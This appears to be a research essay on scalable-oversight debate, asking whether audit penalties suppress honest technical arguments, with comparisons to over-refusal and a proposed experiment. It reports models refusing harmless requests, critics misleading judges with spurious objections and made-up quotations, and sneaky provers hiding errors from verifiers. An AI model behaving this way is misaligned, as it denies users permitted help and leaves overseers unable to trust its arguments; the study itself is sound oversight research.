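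Over-refusal can also be a sensible response to the incentives. The threshold for refusing works like the one for abstaining. If answering a harmful request is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above about 1%. Nearly all requests near that threshold are harmless, so a model that judged every risk correctly would still refuse many harmless requests. Röttger and colleagues accept that some exaggerated caution may be worthwhile for this reason.

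The two tests differ in how well they rule out deliberate caution, the refusal version of the incentive to say less. A question about buying a can of coke carries almost no risk, so a refusal suggests that the model misread the wording. One OR-Bench prompt asks for legitimate ways to keep assets from being discovered, and a cautious model might understand it and still refuse. Much of the over-refusal that remains in 2026 is on prompts like the OR-Bench one, where misattribution and deliberate caution are hard to distinguish.

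### How far the comparison with audits goes

Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to someone else's words. The phrase "can you help me" doesn't become rarer when the model learns to refuse it, because the user writes it. An audit penalizes the debater's own words, so the debater can stop using them. Over-refusal is also easier to notice, because the user sees the refusal. A judge who reads an argument without a hedge can't tell that the debater would once have included one.

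The two cases overlap because a language model's own earlier text affects what it writes next, much as a prompt does. Once the footbridge debater has written six steps of load calculation, those steps influence whether it writes a seventh or concludes. If long calculations often preceded penalties in training, the six steps could become a cue to stop, even when every figure is right.

The training signal differs too. Imitation raises the probability of a fixed response to a fixed prompt, and any harmless examples that might offset its side effects must already be in the data. An audited policy writes its own transcripts, so increases and decreases in the probability of a harmless hedge can largely cancel. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, training on the model's own answers left mathematics unaffected, while imitation nearly eliminated the mathematics answers. The 95.75% figure is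 therefore a poor estimate of how much an audit would suppress, and is more relevant to a developer who turns audited transcripts into a fixed set of examples or into pairs for DPO.

A refusal is also unusually easy to overuse, because the same short sentence fits any request. A debater has no equivalent response, because it will usually lose if it declines to argue. It can use vague wording instead, but the judge may find that less convincing, which limits how common vague wording can become.

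Side effects concentrate on whatever most resembles the penalized material, and this is the refusal-training finding that applies best to audited debaters. It follows from the shared parameters, which work the same way in both kinds of training, and it also held in the reinforcement-learning runs. After reinforcement learning with general examples, Llama 3 would have passed a check on mathematics questions and ordinary chat, even though it refused 67% of the harmless requests on JailbreakBench that resemble harmful ones. Similarly, checking audited debaters only on typical true arguments could miss collateral suppression. A better check would use true arguments that closely resemble those that failed, such as long derivations with hedged figures on the same kinds of question.

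## What the evidence implies for debaters penalized after an audit

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that penalizes whole debate transcripts for falsehoods and measures how the debaters' style changes. A search of arXiv in October 2026 found none. Claims about audited debaters are therefore inferences from the theory and from experiments that trained debaters, or models in similar roles, without such a penalty.

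### How debaters' style changes without audits

Rewarding debaters for winning can change their style even when the reward doesn't score style directly. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had copies of Llama-3-8B argue over questions about short stories, one for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong one. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. After the debaters were trained with a form of DPO, their speeches contained 96% more quoted words, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

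The researchers also trained "consultants", which argue for one answer without an opponent. Their speeches ended up with 70% fewer quoted words, though that drop was barely significant, and the judge became no more accurate. An audit would also give debaters an incentive to say less. Exact quotations are easy to get right, so debaters would probably keep most of them and mostly cut the interpretation around them. But if training misattributes the penalty to the quotations, it could remove them too.

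Kenton and colleagues later used reinforcement learning on mathematics. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when the reward depended on the right answer. Their critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble over the wording of problems. With a weakened judge, it also made up quotations. They penalized only length and formatting, so a false critique reduced the critic's reward only if the judge saw through it. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

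Kenton and colleagues came closest to penalizing a style of argument when they limited the length of critiques. Critiques over 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, lost reward in proportion to the excess. This stopped the critic from winning through length alone, but they concede that it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth. In a run without a critic, they made the generator write its solution in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked lower than without this format and then fell quickly.

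### The cost of writing for a weaker reader

Legibility training is designed to favour arguments that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, on school mathematics. They rewarded it in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, scored highly, and in a "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did the same. They trained the verifier on both kinds of solution over several rounds.

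When a prover was rewarded only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution then found it harder to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable, but it solved fewer problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a success rate of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one rewarded only for correct answers.

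An audited debater would probably lose less accuracy than the helpful prover did, because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure on the explanation also affected how it solved the problem. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the rewritten solutions were right on 56.9%, while a single model that did both jobs got 22.3%. The single model had no private reasoning before it wrote, which Kim and Lee say may also have lowered its score. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

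The debaters in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues reason privately before they write. A penalty that shortens their visible arguments might leave their answers just as accurate, but the judge would see less of the reasoning.

### Which debater loses

Suppressing long technical arguments hurts the honest debater when the truth has no shorter defence. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how an argument that is short for an AI can become too long to write out if each step has to be simple enough for a human to judge.

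Some suppression of long arguments can be justified, because a false argument can use length to hide its flaw. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues without word limits, the critic won on almost every problem, so it must have won on many that the generator had solved correctly. The judge did better with less detail in that setting.

Whether suppression helps or hurts the judge depends on the questions. Suppose that when an honest and a dishonest debater both argue technically, the judge picks the honest one 70% of the time. When both switch to plain arguments, the judge picks the honest one 85% of the time on questions where the truth has a short defence, but only 50% of the time on questions that need a long derivation. With these invented numbers, suppression helps the judge on average as long as fewer than about 43% of the questions need a long derivation. But it lowers the judge's accuracy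 on the difficult questions, for which the developer most wanted a debate.

The opponent's skill at finding flaws also matters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on programming and logic tasks. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and rebuttals made no difference. Technical detail is less dangerous when such a critic can expose flaws the judge would miss. The honest side may have another advantage, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found models most persuasive when they defended positions they believed. If that advantage survives in plain prose, the honest debater loses less from suppression.

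The rules of the debate can make the harm one-sided. Suppose the developer assigns one debater the wrong answer, as Arnesen and colleagues did. An argument for a wrong answer nearly always needs a false premise or a faulty inference, so a thorough auditor will fail it whether it has five steps or 40, and writing less won't reduce that debater's expected penalty. The honest debater's only falsehoods are slips, and a shorter argument is likely to contain fewer of them. A whole-output penalty would therefore push the honest debater toward brevity and leave the dishonest one free to write at whatever length the judge likes, unless the two share parameters and the habit of brevity spreads.

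Letting the debater choose its own answer, as the generator does in Kenton and colleagues' set-up, avoids some of this. The penalty then also encourages it to choose the true answer, which is the purpose of the audit. Their critic has no such choice and gets more reward whenever the judge rejects the solution. By late in training, it rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when prompted to confirm correct ones.

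### When the auditor can locate the flaw

Here the developer can use a located penalty, with some credit for the sound steps to preserve detail, as in the BALTO experiments.

Existing debate training methods already do much of what this requires. Arnesen and colleagues sampled two speeches at each of a debater's turns and scored each speech by the average result of the debates that followed from it. Kenton and colleagues picked a turn at random, kept the earlier turns fixed and sampled several versions of that turn. Both methods compare alternatives with a shared beginning, so they don't penalize the earlier turns. Once the flaw is located, the developer could sample alternatives from the middle of a turn, starting just before the wrong figure. All the alternatives would then contain the same six steps and two hedges.

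The developer can also add sound arguments in the same style as the ones that failed, much as matched harmless examples reduced over-refusal. A result from Kirchner and colleagues suggests that matching the style matters. Under one version of their reward, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had adopted distinct styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognize errors. A model that predicts audit results could likewise rely on style if most of the technical arguments in its training data were false.

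The closest match for a failed transcript is a copy with only the wrong figure corrected. This copy works as an example to imitate, but pairing it with the original in DPO risks making both less likely. Matched examples also made models answer more harmful requests. Similarly, training on sound technical arguments may preserve a style that can also hide flaws.

### When the auditor knows only that the conclusion is false

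In the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano found, the auditor often can't locate the error, as with the two claims about the factors of RSA-2048. If a debater splits its case into 1,024 assertions and one is false, an auditor who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding the false one.

Training can make flaws harder to find. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky prover's solutions, the worst portion of each solution kept scoring very low, while the average score rose from round to round. The false solutions came to consist mostly of sound text around a local error, so a penalty on the whole output falls mostly on that sound text.

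This auditor should direct the penalty at the choice of answer, since that is the part known to be wrong. The developer could do this with the division of labour tested by Kim and Lee, training the solver on the audit results and leaving them out of the training of the model that writes the argument. A false conclusion would then never lead to a penalty on the writer's hedges or derivations. The writer would still need training against a judge or verifier, because the audit would not teach it to be clear.

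When one model does both jobs, the developer can compare each transcript only with others in the same style. In the earlier example, 30% of long transcripts and 10% of short ones fail, with a deduction of 1. If the developer subtracts each length's average reward, a long transcript gets +0.3 when it passes and −0.7 when it fails, and a short one gets +0.1 or −0.9. The average advantage is then zero at both lengths, so the penalty no longer favours short transcripts. But if long arguments fail more often because they hide flaws, training won't discourage them.

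One benefit of judging only the conclusion is that a debater isn't penalized for a mistake along the way if its conclusion is true. Extra steps therefore add no risk, provided the debater settled on its answer before it began to write. Step-by-step audits can assign blame more precisely, but they restore the incentive to say less.

### What prover-estimator debate changes

In older recursive debates, one debater splits a claim into parts and the opponent chooses which part to dispute. An opponent that can't tell which part is false will usually dispute a true one and lose. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent, called the estimator, instead gives a probability for every part. The first debater, called the prover, must then choose a part where it thinks the estimator is wrong.

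Suppose the prover asserts A and "A implies the conclusion", and exactly one of these is false. The estimator gives each a 50% probability of being true. If the prover doesn't know which is false either, it has only an even chance of choosing the true one, so it gains nothing on average by hiding the flaw. With 1,024 assertions, one of them false, the estimator gives each a probability of 1,023/1,024.

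Nobody has to locate the flaw during the debate. The protocol also gives rewards in every round, so each reward covers less text than a whole transcript. By contrast, the judge in Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* evaluates the entire dialogue rather than a single crux. That should make the process less brittle, but a penalty based on the verdict would apply to everything the debater wrote.

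The estimator's probabilities could also partly replace hedges, since they show which claims are doubtful even if the prover states every claim without qualification. But the guarantee for honest provers covers only stable arguments, and the footbridge derivation isn't stable. Its author would need a stable argument, perhaps one with several independent load calculations, and might not find one.

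Experiments have not yet tested this promise. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play both roles on questions about long passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate with a larger model, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou call the failure structural and not a product of scale. However, the smallest prover hardly changed during training, and it received at most 20 updates, one every five iterations for up to 100 iterations. The small models' failure to learn the game is little evidence of how well-trained players would behave. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they did not measure obfuscation and that their results do not refute the theory.

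### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment on collateral suppression needs true and false arguments in both plain and technical styles. Researchers could choose questions that the debater answers correctly about equally often in either style. In some of its sound transcripts, they would then change one figure to a wrong value that the debater sometimes writes itself, and let the debater continue from there. They would know where each planted error was, and the debater would have written almost everything else.

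In the first condition, the experimenters would plant an error in 20% of the transcripts in each style. Style would not affect the chance of a penalty, so the debater would have no incentive to avoid technical arguments. In the second, they would plant errors in 30% of the technical transcripts and 10% of the plain ones, which would create that incentive. If the auditor penalizes only planted errors, each transcript has at most one penalized error, and a whole-output penalty is the same total size as a located one. Located penalties would then not punish length more heavily than whole-output penalties, as they normally do.

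Each condition would compare several copies of the debater, trained with the same judge.

| Penalty | What the copy helps to measure |
| --- | --- |
| None | Changes in style caused by the judge or by training in general |
| Whole transcript | The full effect of the audit |
| Planted error only | The effect that remains when the blame is in the right place |
| One random sound step in the same transcript | Whether penalizing less text is enough to protect the style |
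| Planted error, with credit for sound steps | Whether credit preserves detail |

Raters who don't know which copy wrote each argument should measure how often true arguments on new questions are technical, before and after training, counting hedges and derivation steps separately. If technical arguments become rarer under the whole-transcript penalty when error rates are equal, the cause is misattribution or chance, which researchers can distinguish by repeating the training runs. If the located penalty prevents the drop and the random one doesn't, it matters where the blame is placed. Any further drop under the whole-transcript penalty in the second condition would mostly reflect the incentive.

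Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% with 80% power takes about 390 true arguments from each copy, if the arguments are independent. The researchers should first audit every transcript, then repeat the experiment auditing only one in 100 to measure the effect of the extra noise.

Finally, the trained copies should debate each other before the judge, with one side honest and the other dishonest. Half of the questions would have a short sound argument and half would not. If the honest side wins less often after whole-transcript penalties on the questions without a short sound argument, the penalties have removed arguments it needed. If it wins more often on the questions with one, the penalties have also made flaws harder to hide, and the developer can weigh one effect against the other.
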